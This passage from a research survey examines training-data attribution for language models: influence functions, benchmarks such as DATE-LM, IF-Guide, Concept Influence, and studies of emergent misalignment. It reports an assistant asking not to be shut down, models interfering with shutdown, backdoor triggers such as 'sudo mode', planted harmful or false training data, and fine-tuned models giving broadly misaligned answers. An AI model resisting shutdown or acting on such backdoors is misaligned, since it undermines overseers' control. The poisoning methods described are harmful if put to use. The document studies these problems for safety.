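The best evidence for the researchers' reading is that, according to Grosse, the assistant didn't give this sort of answer when they asked about staplers instead of paperclips. A model that was planning should seek resources and a well-defended factory for either product, while one that was imitating writing about AI risk would react specifically to the word "paperclips". Grosse mentioned this result only in passing and gave no numbers.

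The researchers report no comparable test for the shutdown query. They could have told the assistant that shutting down would serve its goals better, which should make a planner more willing to agree. The wording of the answer weakly suggests imitation, because the assistant said it enjoyed living and didn't mention any task that a shutdown would interrupt. More recent behavior is harder to interpret. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* cites a finding by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task.

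Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did the kind of retraining that the 2023 study lacked. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove general discussion of AI and negative portrayals of intelligent machines, including Hal. They replaced the removed text, 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, with repeats of other texts. They trained two other models on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

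They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful to an AI seeking power or survival. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios based on articles but not those based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
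|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI texts removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the AI texts clearly lowered the rate. Adding documents about misaligned AI had a small effect, but not in the textbook scenarios. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The study did not compare these results with removing texts at random, and its error bars cover variation across prompt wordings but not across training runs, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours each.

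This result somewhat favors imitation, because a model that inferred the value of survival on its own should depend less on training text about AI. But a model trained on almost no text about AI may lack the information it needs to plan as an AI.

Tice and colleagues also gave all the models the same SFT and DPO. With a prompt that encouraged good behavior, the model that had seen extra documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. But the model that had seen extra documents about *misaligned* AI also ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning had reversed a pretraining effect, so it is risky to explain an assistant's answer with attribution scores from a pretrained model.

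### Which claims the shutdown case supports

The shutdown case supports a *resemblance* claim for the six texts about AI or survival. It also gives some support to the narrow *reweighting* claim that slightly more weight on the Hal scene would make a pretrained 52-billion-parameter model slightly more likely to produce this exact answer. The researchers checked their estimates for the shutdown query against the PBRF, but only for the 810-million-parameter model.

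The case does not support a *removal* claim. Even if the formula were exact, the scores are so low that removing any one of these texts would barely change the probability of the answer. Tice and colleagues provide evidence that removing writing about AI as a whole has an effect, but they used other models and did not select texts by influence. There is also no evidence of *sufficiency*, because nobody trained a model on the top-ranked texts to see whether it would ask not to be shut down.

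## Finding harmful training records when the answer is known

Nobody knows which texts taught the assistant to ask not to be shut down, so that ranking can't be checked against a correct answer. Many researchers avoid this problem by planting harmful examples themselves. They mix some into an ordinary fine-tuning set, train a model once on the mixture, and use harmful answers as queries. They then count how many of the planted examples an attribution method ranks near the top.

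Testing a method against labels differs from testing it against retraining, because a label records what an example says or where it came from, not how it affected the model. A planted example may have almost no effect because dozens of others teach the same thing or because the model already behaved that way. Unlabeled examples may also have a large effect, for instance by teaching the model to answer every request in full. A method that correctly ranked examples by their effect would then do badly on the label test, while a method that merely recognizes harmful text would do well.

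### A negative result on two 7-billion-parameter models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, answered their own question mostly in the negative. Li and colleagues published the paper at a language-processing conference in November 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral chat models with LoRA and compared four ways of ranking the data:

- *Gradient product*: multiply the query's gradient by the training example's gradient, with no curvature correction.
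- *LiSSA*: the same, with a step-by-step estimate of the inverse Hessian.
- *DataInf*: the same, with a faster approximation that works best with LoRA.
- *Representation similarity*: compare the model's internal activations at the last token of each text. This measures resemblance, not influence.

The table shows how often the top-ranked training example was of the right kind for Llama 2. "Chance" is the share of all training examples that are of the right kind.

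| Task | Chance | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 20 of 40 examples | 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful answers, 20 of 250 examples | 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Naming the emotion in a sentence | 20% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Altering a sentence (such as removing vowels) | 10% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 39.0% | 100% |
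| Arithmetic word problems | 10% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor with five trigger phrases | 17% | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

In the harmful-answer task, the labels identified the cause of the misbehavior well, at least for the planted examples as a group. Llama 2 complied with 90.48 percent of new harmful requests after training on the mixture of planted and harmless examples, compared with 0.48 percent after training on harmless examples alone. Problems with the labels are therefore unlikely to explain why the gradient methods failed on this task.

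A score of 0.1 percent is also far worse than guessing. The methods must have ranked harmless examples highest for almost every query. For a question about insider trading, the gradient product and LiSSA both returned an explanation of linear regression, and DataInf returned tips for recycling paper. A few examples with very large gradients could cause this, because a product of gradients grows with their length.

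Representation similarity did less well beyond the top-ranked result. With 250 examples, its top 20 contained about half of the harmful examples for Llama 2 and only 16 percent for Mistral, so deleting Mistral's top 20 for a typical query would have left most of the harmful data in place.

The backdoor task is the least informative. In a backdoor attack, a phrase such as "sudo mode" makes the model comply with harmful requests. Li and colleagues counted a training example as correct only if it contained the same phrase as the query, although examples with other phrases also teach harmful compliance. A plain text search for the phrase would therefore do very well.

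The experiments did not include retraining a model without the top-ranked harmful examples, so they don't show whether removing those examples would fix its behavior. For the emotion, sentence and arithmetic tasks, they did include fine-tuning new models on only the examples each method selected, which tests whether those examples are enough to learn the task. The examples selected by representation similarity produced better models on emotion and sentences, and all the methods tied on arithmetic.

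### Three explanations for the failure

Li and colleagues blame the curvature approximation, uncertain convergence, and a mismatch between changes in parameters and changes in behavior.

Their argument about curvature is that a model fine-tuned with LoRA has a Hessian with few curved directions. Once the damping constant λ is added, the inverse is then close to simple division by λ:

‖(H + λI)⁻¹ − I/λ‖ ≈ ‖H‖/λ²

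If so, the correction does almost nothing, and LiSSA and DataInf reduce to the gradient product. But the derivation holds only if the curvature is small compared with λ, and confining the curvature to a few directions doesn't guarantee that. In a direction where the curvature is 9λ, the inverse gives a tenth of the movement that dividing by λ would. Training gradients also tend to lie in the curved directions, because the usual approximations build the curvature matrix from such gradients. Li and colleagues illustrated their theorem with random matrices, not with the Hessian of a fine-tuned model.

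A simpler explanation is that LiSSA matched the gradient product because it ran for only 10 steps, when an accurate estimate can take thousands. The experiments therefore give little evidence of what a good curvature estimate would do, and they didn't include EK-FAC. Kreer, Wu and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty in conference slides from 2026. The Hessian is singular, meaning that the loss has no curvature in some directions, so the Hessian can't be inverted without damping. They propose averaging over nearby parameter settings instead.

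To examine convergence, Li and colleagues scored the data at successive checkpoints. Representation similarity stayed accurate, while the gradient methods stayed poor and unstable. The PBRF gives the influence formula a meaning wherever training stops, so a failure to converge doesn't by itself make the scores wrong. The length of training may be a bigger problem. Once a model has fitted an example closely, the gradient on that example is near zero, and so is its score, even if the example had a large effect on the model earlier. The harmful-answer runs allowed up to 50 passes through at most 250 examples, which could easily be enough for this to happen.

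The third explanation is the weakest, though Li and colleagues consider it the most fundamental. They found that training Llama 2 on harmless data and training it on harmful data moved its parameters the same distance, 0.13, but the harmless data changed its rate of harmful compliance by 0.24 points and the harmful data changed it by 90.71. This shows that distance doesn't predict behavior, but influence functions don't use distance. They multiply the movement by the gradient of the measured behavior, so two moves of equal length can have very different effects if their directions differ. There is still a mismatch between the log-probability of one answer and the rate of harmful compliance, but the distances provide no evidence about it.

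### DATE-LM: labels and retraining on the same data

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for three uses of attribution: selecting training data, finding toxic examples, and tracing facts. It includes simple baselines that many earlier studies left out, and some of its tests check the same rankings against both labels and retraining.

Gradient methods did worst at selecting data. Jiao and colleagues had each method choose 10,000 of 200,000 examples for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Neither gradient method beat the average random selection on any of three tests of knowledge, math and reasoning. A version of representation similarity beat it on two and tied on the third. For pretraining, every method beat random selection slightly. A classifier that rates how educational a text is did best at the later of two checkpoints, while gradient similarity took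 about ten times as much computation.

The toxicity test used 66 to 97 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 ordinary conversations. The detection score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and below 0.01 for a random one. Methods that compared only the direction of gradients generally did better than those that also used their length. On the 8-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.57, against 0.37 with length included. This fits the suspicion that a few large gradients spoiled Li and colleagues' rankings. EK-FAC scored only slightly higher than a plain gradient product on the two smaller models (0.57 against 0.52, and 0.61 against 0.55), so a better estimate of curvature would probably not have improved those rankings much.

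Jiao and colleagues then removed the top 30 examples chosen by each of four methods and retrained. LESS and GradSafe both use gradients, and LESS compares their directions after adjusting for the optimizer. Wildguard is a language model trained to recognize harmful text. The table's last column shows the share of answers that an LLM judge gave the worst possible safety score, averaged over three models and three datasets.

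| Examples removed | Average detection score | Worst-rated answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.6% |
| Wildguard's top 30 | 0.83 | 48.9% |
| Representation similarity's top 30 | 0.81 | 47.1% |
| GradSafe's top 30 | 0.55 | 46.7% |
| LESS's top 30 | 0.68 | 40.7% |
| All unsafe examples | – | 40.1% |

The method that best detected the unsafe examples reduced the behavior least when its selections were removed. Removing the 30 examples LESS selected helped about as much as leaving out all the unsafe ones, even though at least half of the unsafe examples must have remained in the training data. The individual rates are noisy, since the percentages imply only 10 or 30 test prompts per dataset, each answered five times. The experiment also had no random-removal baseline and wasn't repeated with another seed. But removing LESS's selections gave the lowest rate of the behavior in all nine combinations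 of model and dataset, which is unlikely to be luck.

On the jailbreak dataset, Wildguard and LESS both ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly for the smaller models, so each must have removed about 30 of the same 70 unsafe examples. A label test can't measure which 30 mattered more. The labels also explain little of the behavior here. In the table's last row, models trained without any unsafe examples still gave worst-rated answers 40 percent of the time, whereas in Li and colleagues' experiment the harmful examples accounted for nearly all of the behavior.

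The two standards disagreed more sharply on facts. On an existing dataset in which training examples share many words with the query, BM25 ranked 78 percent of the supporting examples in its top 50 for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, compared with 17 percent for LESS. Yet retraining without LESS's top 10 lowered the model's completion rate further, to 37 percent of the facts, compared with 49 percent without BM25's top 10. Two Llama models showed the same pattern.

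Jiao and colleagues built another dataset to reduce the advantage of shared words. They planted consistent falsehoods, such as replacing "Italy" with "Canada", in half the training examples about each chosen entity. On the 8-billion-parameter model, gradient similarity and representation similarity were equally good at finding the altered examples, with 63 percent in the top 50. After retraining without the 10 examples per entity that gradient similarity ranked highest, the model repeated the falsehood on 1 percent of the test questions. The figure was 20 percent when representation similarity's top 10 were removed instead. The test used only questions that the original model had always answered falsely, so any retraining would bring some improvement, but that doesn't explain the gap between the methods.

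### Refusals and the model's own answers

Attribution methods did much worse when Jiao and colleagues added refusals of harmful requests to the toxicity data. A refusal shares its topic and often its wording with an unsafe example but should have the opposite effect on the model. With refusals added, detection scores on the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.63 to 0.37 for LESS and from 0.99 to 0.59 for representation similarity. Wildguard's score barely changed. Deleting refusals could make a model less safe, so this failure probably matters for removing data as well as for labeling it, but the retraining tests did not include the added refusals.

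The choice of query mattered even more. In the main tests, the query was an unsafe answer from the same dataset as the planted examples. When Jiao and colleagues instead used unsafe answers that the Pythia model had written, the detection score of LESS fell from 1.00 to 0.002 on one dataset and from 0.72 to 0.006 on another. Every other gradient method also fell to roughly the level of a random ranking on those two datasets. The usual label test is therefore much easier than investigating real misbehavior, where the investigator normally has only the model's own answers to start from.

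Jiao and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy gradients, and there is a mathematical reason to expect noise. If answers are sampled from the model, the gradients of their log-probabilities average to zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1. Averaging over only the harmful answers gives the gradient of the log-probability of answering harmfully, which is what an investigator wants. But with few answers, the noise from their wording can easily be larger than this signal.

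### IF-Guide: scoring tokens instead of documents

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first found that the standard method worked poorly on pretraining data. They trained Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model, on a billion tokens of web text. They used EK-FAC to score every training document by its influence on a large set of toxic completions, removed the highest-scoring documents, and trained again from scratch. Removing up to 10 percent of the data reduced toxicity by at most about 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by a third but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text.

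This was a retraining test, so the poor result can't be blamed on labels. Coalson and colleagues changed both the scoring and what they did with the scores:

1. *Subtract a harmless query.* Toxic and harmless completions both contain words like "the", so they subtracted the average gradient of harmless completions from that of toxic ones. Influence on ordinary language then largely cancels out.
2. *Score each token.* A document's loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so its influence splits into one score per token. A toxic sentence in a long harmless article can then stand out.
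3. *Choose tokens from suspicious documents.* They kept tokens in the top 1 percent of scores, starting with documents that contained many of them, and added the neighboring token on each side. They stopped at 2 percent of all tokens.
4. *Penalize the chosen tokens.* Instead of deleting the tokens, they trained the model to make them less likely.

In the sign convention used for influence scores so far, the score of token j is

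−(ḡ_toxic − ḡ_harmless)ᵀ G⁻¹ ∇L(token j)

where each ḡ is the average gradient of the log-probability of one set of completions, and the new training loss is

(loss on the other tokens) − λ × (loss on the chosen tokens)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with damping. They used λ = 1.

The toxicity test used up to 10,000 prompts, with 25 short completions generated for each. The table shows the share of prompts for which a classifier rated at least one completion as toxic.

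| Method | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.0% | 59.1% | 59.3% |
| Removing documents with banned words | 39.0% | 44.8% | 42.2% |
| Removing documents a classifier calls toxic | 30.4% | 35.7% | 35.0% |
| DPO after training | 33.0% | 43.3% | 47.8% |
| Steering each word with a reward model | 9.4% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| IF-Guide | 5.4% | 6.5% | 8.5% |

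The same classifier chose the toxic queries and measured the result, which could make IF-Guide look more effective than it is. With a different classifier, built to detect subtler forms of toxicity, the toxicity rate for Pythia-1B still fell from 56.3 to 23.0 percent. IF-Guide also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, for which lower is better, rose by 19 percent for Pythia-1B and 29 percent for Llama.

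Much of the improvement comes from the penalty and so isn't evidence about attribution. A separate experiment on Pythia-410M helps to separate the penalty's effect from that of ignoring the chosen tokens. When Coalson and colleagues set λ to zero, so that the model didn't learn to predict those tokens, the toxicity rate fell from 57.5 to about 26 percent. The penalty reduced it further, to about 9 percent. Ignoring 2 percent of the tokens therefore achieved roughly two-thirds of the reduction, which is good evidence for a removal claim about those tokens as a group. The resulting toxicity rate was also lower than the 33.4 percent achieved on the same model by filtering whole documents with the toxicity classifier.

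It is less clear that this result is due to influence functions. The classifier filtered documents while IF-Guide selected tokens, so the two methods differed in more than the use of influence functions. Nobody tested a classifier that picks out toxic words or phrases. The results also depended heavily on how many neighboring tokens were included on each side, and an investigator wouldn't know which number to use in advance. The toxicity rate was 43 percent with none, 9 percent with one, and 45 percent with two.

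Scores from one model worked almost as well for training another. Using Pythia-160M to choose the tokens for a larger model changed the toxicity rate by a few points at most and cut the time to score a billion tokens from 145 hours on Llama-3.2-1B to 7.5. The similar toxicity rates suggest that the scores mostly reflect which text tends to make models toxic in general, rather than the particular history of the model under investigation.

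### How far the methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods with one another without testing which was right. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, and shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models with up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, and had every method score 1,000 random documents per model.

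Methods from different families ranked documents quite differently. Schoenegger and Roth took random pairs of documents and used one method's scores to predict which document another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65 percent only when one method used shared words and the other used text embeddings. Gradient-based and embedding-based rankings were barely correlated. These patterns were similar across base models.

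Even within the gradient family, rankings with and without a curvature correction had almost no correlation on average, although each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of examples without agreeing on the full ranking. The two methods might instead match on some queries and give opposite rankings on others, which would also produce an average correlation near zero. They would still do well on the test, because it fits a separate prediction rule for each query and that rule can reverse the order, so an exactly opposite ranking counts as perfectly predictable. On queries where the rankings are opposite, the records that one method would delete first are the ones the other would delete last.

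Some of the disagreement may be what *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* calls specification mismatch, so it doesn't show that any method is inaccurate. But Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could exploit it by picking the method that supports a desired claim about the data, even after other methods had given negative results. For example, a developer who wanted to blame a supplier's dataset for a model's toxic answers could try all 12 methods and publish only the most incriminating list.

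An honest investigator could make the same mistake by trying methods until the top documents look plausible, which favors methods that measure resemblance. The investigator could prevent this by choosing the method and query before seeing any rankings, or by reporting every method tried. If retraining is feasible, the investigator could also choose between methods by retraining without each one's top examples, and without an equal number of random examples as a control.

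## Emergent misalignment: which bad examples do the damage

Researchers can retrain models many times when they study emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that can follow training on narrowly harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, compared with 0 percent before fine-tuning. The rate for GPT-4.1 was about 50 percent.

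The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank first when they asked it for quick ways to make money.

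Wang and colleagues think that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a toxic persona the model learned in pretraining. They found a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to this persona. Adding the direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

Emergent misalignment is a good test for attribution. The comparison with correct answers shows that a few thousand known examples cause the misalignment, and training on them for one pass with LoRA takes little compute. Bad car advice also shares few words with a plan to rob a bank, so a method can't succeed just by matching text. The comparison doesn't show whether all the bad examples contribute equally.

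### Influence on a concept

An ordinary influence function traces the exact wording of an answer, including phrases unrelated to the misbehavior. *Concept Influence* instead traces how strongly the answer activates a concept such as "evil". Its concept directions follow earlier work on persona vectors, which compares a model's activations under system prompts written to elicit opposite traits.

Let a(x) be the activations at one layer on text x, and let v be the concept's direction. The measured behavior is f(x) = vᵀa(x), the activation along that direction. The influence of a training example z is then

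−∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the usual formula with a different f, and it still requires some text x. The researchers used the fine-tuned model's five worst answers, as rated by a judge. They chose layer 20 in one model and layer 16 in the other. Layers after the chosen one can't affect its activations, so the score leaves out anything the model learns in them.

The paper then derives two cheaper scores by a series of approximations:

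1. Ignore the curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. The score becomes −∇f(x)ᵀ∇L(z).
2. Split both gradients with the chain rule. Let J(x) describe how each activation responds to each parameter, and let g(z) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The score is now −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ g(z).
3. Replace J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix, which leaves −vᵀg(z).
4. Replace −g(z) with the difference between the activations on the training answer and those on the answer the model would give by itself. This is the *projection difference*: vᵀ[a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)].
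5. Leave out the model's own answer. This is the *vector filter*: vᵀa(training answer).

Step 3 loses the most information because it drops the matrix J(x)J(z)ᵀ, which describes how far the effect of training on z carries over to x. This is what an investigator wants to know, and without the matrix the score no longer depends on the text x. Step 4 is a plausible substitution but not a strict derivation, since a gradient is not the same as a difference between two answers. The vector filter therefore measures resemblance to the concept, even though it started out as an influence function.

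The vector filter and the projection difference can rank the same examples differently. Suppose a bad loan tip scores 3 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer to the same question scores 1, while a villain's monologue and the model's own version of it both score 5. The vector filter uses only the example's score, so it ranks the monologue first, by 5 to 3. The projection difference subtracts the score of the model's own answer, so it ranks the loan tip first, by 2 to 0. The model already writes villains that way and has little to learn from the monologue.

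The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples.

| Method | Seconds | Main work for each example |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 | Read the activations |
| Projection difference | 142 | Also generate the model's own answer |
| Influence function | 1,161 | Compute a gradient |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Compute a gradient |

At these rates, the vector filter would take about 16 hours to process a million examples, and an influence function would take more than 13 days. The times for the gradient methods don't include computing the inverse Hessian.

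### Results on half-harmless data

*Concept Influence* tested the four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The four datasets contained extreme political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Half of each dataset was harmless. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the mixture, ranked the examples, and retrained after removing the highest- or lowest-ranked ones. An LLM judge scored the models' answers for evil and for sycophancy.

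Concept Influence did best on all four datasets for evil in Qwen. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference did best on the opinions and medical advice datasets. In Llama, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a concept direction, although the insecure code didn't make Llama misaligned.

The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the math problems. A wrong sum contains nothing evil, so it can make a model more evil only through what the model learns from it, which the vector filter doesn't measure. *Concept Influence* therefore recommends the scores that need little compute when the training data and the behavior are closely related, and gradient methods when they are only distantly related.

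The researchers also grouped the training data by topic using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more interpretable features. They traced an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Influence functions gave high scores to groups about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence gave high scores to groups about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories. The top group's score was nearly 2,000 times higher under Concept Influence, but this means little because the two methods measure different quantities. Retraining without each method's top groups gives better evidence, and removing the groups chosen by Concept Influence reduced the evil score more.

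A common weakness of these experiments is that when half the data is harmless, a method can do well just by separating harmful examples from harmless ones. This could explain why the most influential 10 to 20 percent of the insecure-code dataset produced a much more "evil" model than the full dataset. According to Betley and colleagues, Wang's group found that insecure code causes emergent misalignment only when it makes up at least 75 percent of the data. A subset with less harmless code could reach that threshold regardless of which insecure examples it contained.

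### Ranking examples that are all bad

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by training on bad advice alone. They used Wang's wrong answers about careers, education and cars, fine-tuning on 5,900 examples from one field at a time. Their starting model was the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after SFT but before DPO.

They then asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, and had another language model score the answers from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9. They counted answers that scored below 3 as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95 percent of the answers scored as aligned.

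Instead of tracing the log-probability of particular bad answers, Paulo and colleagues used a method from reinforcement learning that estimates the gradient of the *average* judge score. With s as the degree of misalignment of an answer, the estimate is

∇f ≈ average of (s − mean s for that question) × ∇ log p(answer)

Suppose four answers to a question have misalignment scores of 9, 9, 1 and 1. Subtracting the mean, 5, gives weights of +4, +4, −4 and −4. Anything the good and bad answers have in common, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancels out.

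To test the ranking, they removed part of the data and retrained 12 times, with four sets of starting values and three data orders. The table shows the results for career advice.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | About 45% |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| 20% rated most harmful by Wildguard | No significant change |
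| 20% rated least harmful by Wildguard | About 47% |

These differences are probably too large to be noise. If the rate had a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the standard error of the difference between two 12-run averages would be about 0.8 points. The results hardly changed when the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training constant. Ranking the examples by length or training loss predicted little or nothing.

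Although the queries came from the same 44 questions that measured the outcome, scores based on only 22 of them worked about as well on the full set. Scores based on one type of question, such as those about safety, also predicted misalignment on the other types.

This is good evidence that removing the most influential fifth of the examples as a group reduces misalignment, but the effect is small. After 1,180 examples are deleted, the model still gives misaligned answers 40 percent of the time. Discarding the whole dataset would be a far better way to repair it.

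### Small subsets and tenths of the ranking

The choice of bad examples mattered much more when the researchers trained on small subsets. One subset of 295 examples, or 5 percent of the data, produced misalignment rates of up to 60 percent, while another of the same size produced only 20 percent. Even a random 5 percent led to slightly more misalignment than the full dataset did.

Training once on 1 percent of the data, or 59 examples, caused little misalignment. When the researchers repeated the examples to match the full amount of training, the most influential 1 percent produced most of the misalignment seen with the full dataset, while the least influential 1 percent barely raised it.

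A few hundred examples can produce all of the misalignment, but deleting more than a thousand of the most influential examples prevents little of it.

A few very harmful examples and a few weak ones could separate the two ends of a ranking even if the thousands of examples in between were interchangeable. To check whether the scores are also informative in the middle, Paulo and colleagues sorted the data by influence, divided it into tenths, and trained separate models on each tenth. Training on the top tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the bottom tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. The rate mostly fell from one tenth to the next, so the scores are informative throughout the ranking.

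The least influential 20 percent of examples may cause less broad misalignment partly because models learn the narrow task less well from them. Models trained on these examples gave bad advice in the original field slightly less than 80 percent of the time, instead of about 95 percent.

### A near-perfect classifier that ranks less well

Wildguard, the safety classifier in the table, is better than EK-FAC at telling bad advice from good. Paulo and colleagues mixed bad advice with an equal amount of good advice and measured how often each method ranked a random bad example above a random good one. Wildguard did so 99.98 percent of the time and EK-FAC 91.71 percent.

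All the examples in the top 20 percent of Wildguard's ranking were bad advice, compared with about 96 percent of EK-FAC's. But retraining without EK-FAC's selection left the model slightly less misaligned than retraining without Wildguard's. When all the data was bad advice, as in the table, EK-FAC's advantage was much larger.

A classifier can separate good advice from bad perfectly without showing which bad examples contribute most to misalignment. For example, it might give every piece of good advice a harmfulness score below 0.5 and every piece of bad advice a score between 0.99 and 1, with the bad examples in random order. Wildguard's ranking was better than random, since training on its top and bottom tenths produced different misalignment rates, but it was mostly less informative than the influence scores.

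This supports Jiao and colleagues' earlier finding that the best method for detecting unsafe examples can be a poor way to choose which ones to remove. The new evidence is stronger because it includes a random-removal baseline and 12 runs per condition. However, Wildguard was not designed to grade bad career advice, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that better measures of harmfulness may exist.

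### Simple gradient similarity nearly matches EK-FAC

Paulo and colleagues also tried a much simpler score, the cosine similarity between the query's gradient and each training example's gradient. It compares only the directions of the gradients, ignoring their lengths and the curvature of the loss. They reduced the computation further by compressing the gradients with random projections. On all three datasets, this score was almost as good as EK-FAC for choosing examples to remove.

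Why the curvature mattered so little is unclear. One possible reason is that a single pass of LoRA training is short, so an example's effect may stay close to that of one gradient step. Comparing only directions may also have helped, as it generally did in Jiao and colleagues' toxicity test. The result might not hold for longer training or for pretraining.

The query may matter more than the curvature. Jiao and colleagues found that gradient methods became almost useless when the query was an unsafe answer written by the model itself. Paulo and colleagues also used the model's own answers, but combined 440 of them and subtracted what good and bad answers had in common. Nobody has tested directly whether this explains the difference in their results.

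### Scores transfer only partly between models

If influence depended only on the text, one model's scores would work for any other. Paulo and colleagues tested this with ten more Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. All of them became misaligned after training on the bad advice. Removing the 20 percent of examples that a model's own scores ranked most influential always left less misalignment than removing the 20 percent ranked least influential.

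Those examples often differed between models. For car advice, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Two training runs of the same model gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so even models that responded to the data identically would have a correlation below 1.

Correlations between scores could reflect errors in the scores, so the researchers also tested the scores by retraining models. They filtered Olmo's training data using scores from Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Filtering with these scores generally had some effect, but filtering with Olmo's own scores worked better. The pattern was the same when they retrained Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B instead.

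Scores from models in the same family didn't clearly agree more than scores from models in different families, and scores from another family sometimes transferred best. One model's scores could also work well for a second model but not the other way around. A developer therefore can't assume that a small model from the same family is a good stand-in for a large one.

This differs from IF-Guide's results on toxic language, where a 160-million-parameter model chose tokens almost as well as the larger models did. IF-Guide had to find toxic text among ordinary text, a task on which most models probably give similar results. Ranking thousands of examples that are all bad seems to depend more on the particular model.

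### What makes an example influential

The researchers couldn't say what makes one piece of bad advice more damaging than another. They had an LLM judge rate the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, potential harm, subtlety and the user's vulnerability. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by EK-FAC did.

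The published examples fit this partial explanation. In one of the ten most influential, someone asks how to explain a three-year career gap and is told to claim they were working undercover for an intelligence agency. In another, a digital strategist asks about courses and is told that the best way to advance is to avoid all formal education and post on social media at random. The least influential examples are often just unhelpful. An experienced software engineer who wants advanced training gets a link to a beginners' course, and a business analyst moving into sales gets the fairly reasonable suggestion to practice pitches on friends.

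Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. They compared whole datasets, and their judge treated absurd answers as incoherent, which may have lowered the measured misalignment rate for the obviously wrong data. Perhaps an answer needs to be clearly wrong to have much effect and making it ridiculous adds nothing, but no experiment has tested this.

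Other researchers have explained parts of emergent misalignment through properties of the data:

- *Distance*: Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test question was from the center of the training data in the original model's activations. Questions closer to the training data led to more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation between distance and evil of −0.73. This overstates how predictable a single question is, because they averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and used the layer that worked best.
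- *Format*: Li and colleagues also compared the same harmful content written as advice and as code. Misalignment was 52.5 percent lower on average in the less effective format.
- *Task*: Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment spreads more to questions with the same task as the training data, such as giving advice or summarizing, than to questions on the same topic.
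- *The original model*: Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning can help predict how aligned its answer will be afterwards.

These findings help explain which datasets are dangerous and which questions will get bad answers. They don't explain why some of Paulo's examples do more damage than others, since all 5,900 pieces of career advice share a format, a task and a topic. The advice closest to the test questions might still do the most damage, which would be easy to check by comparing each example's distance from those questions with its influence.

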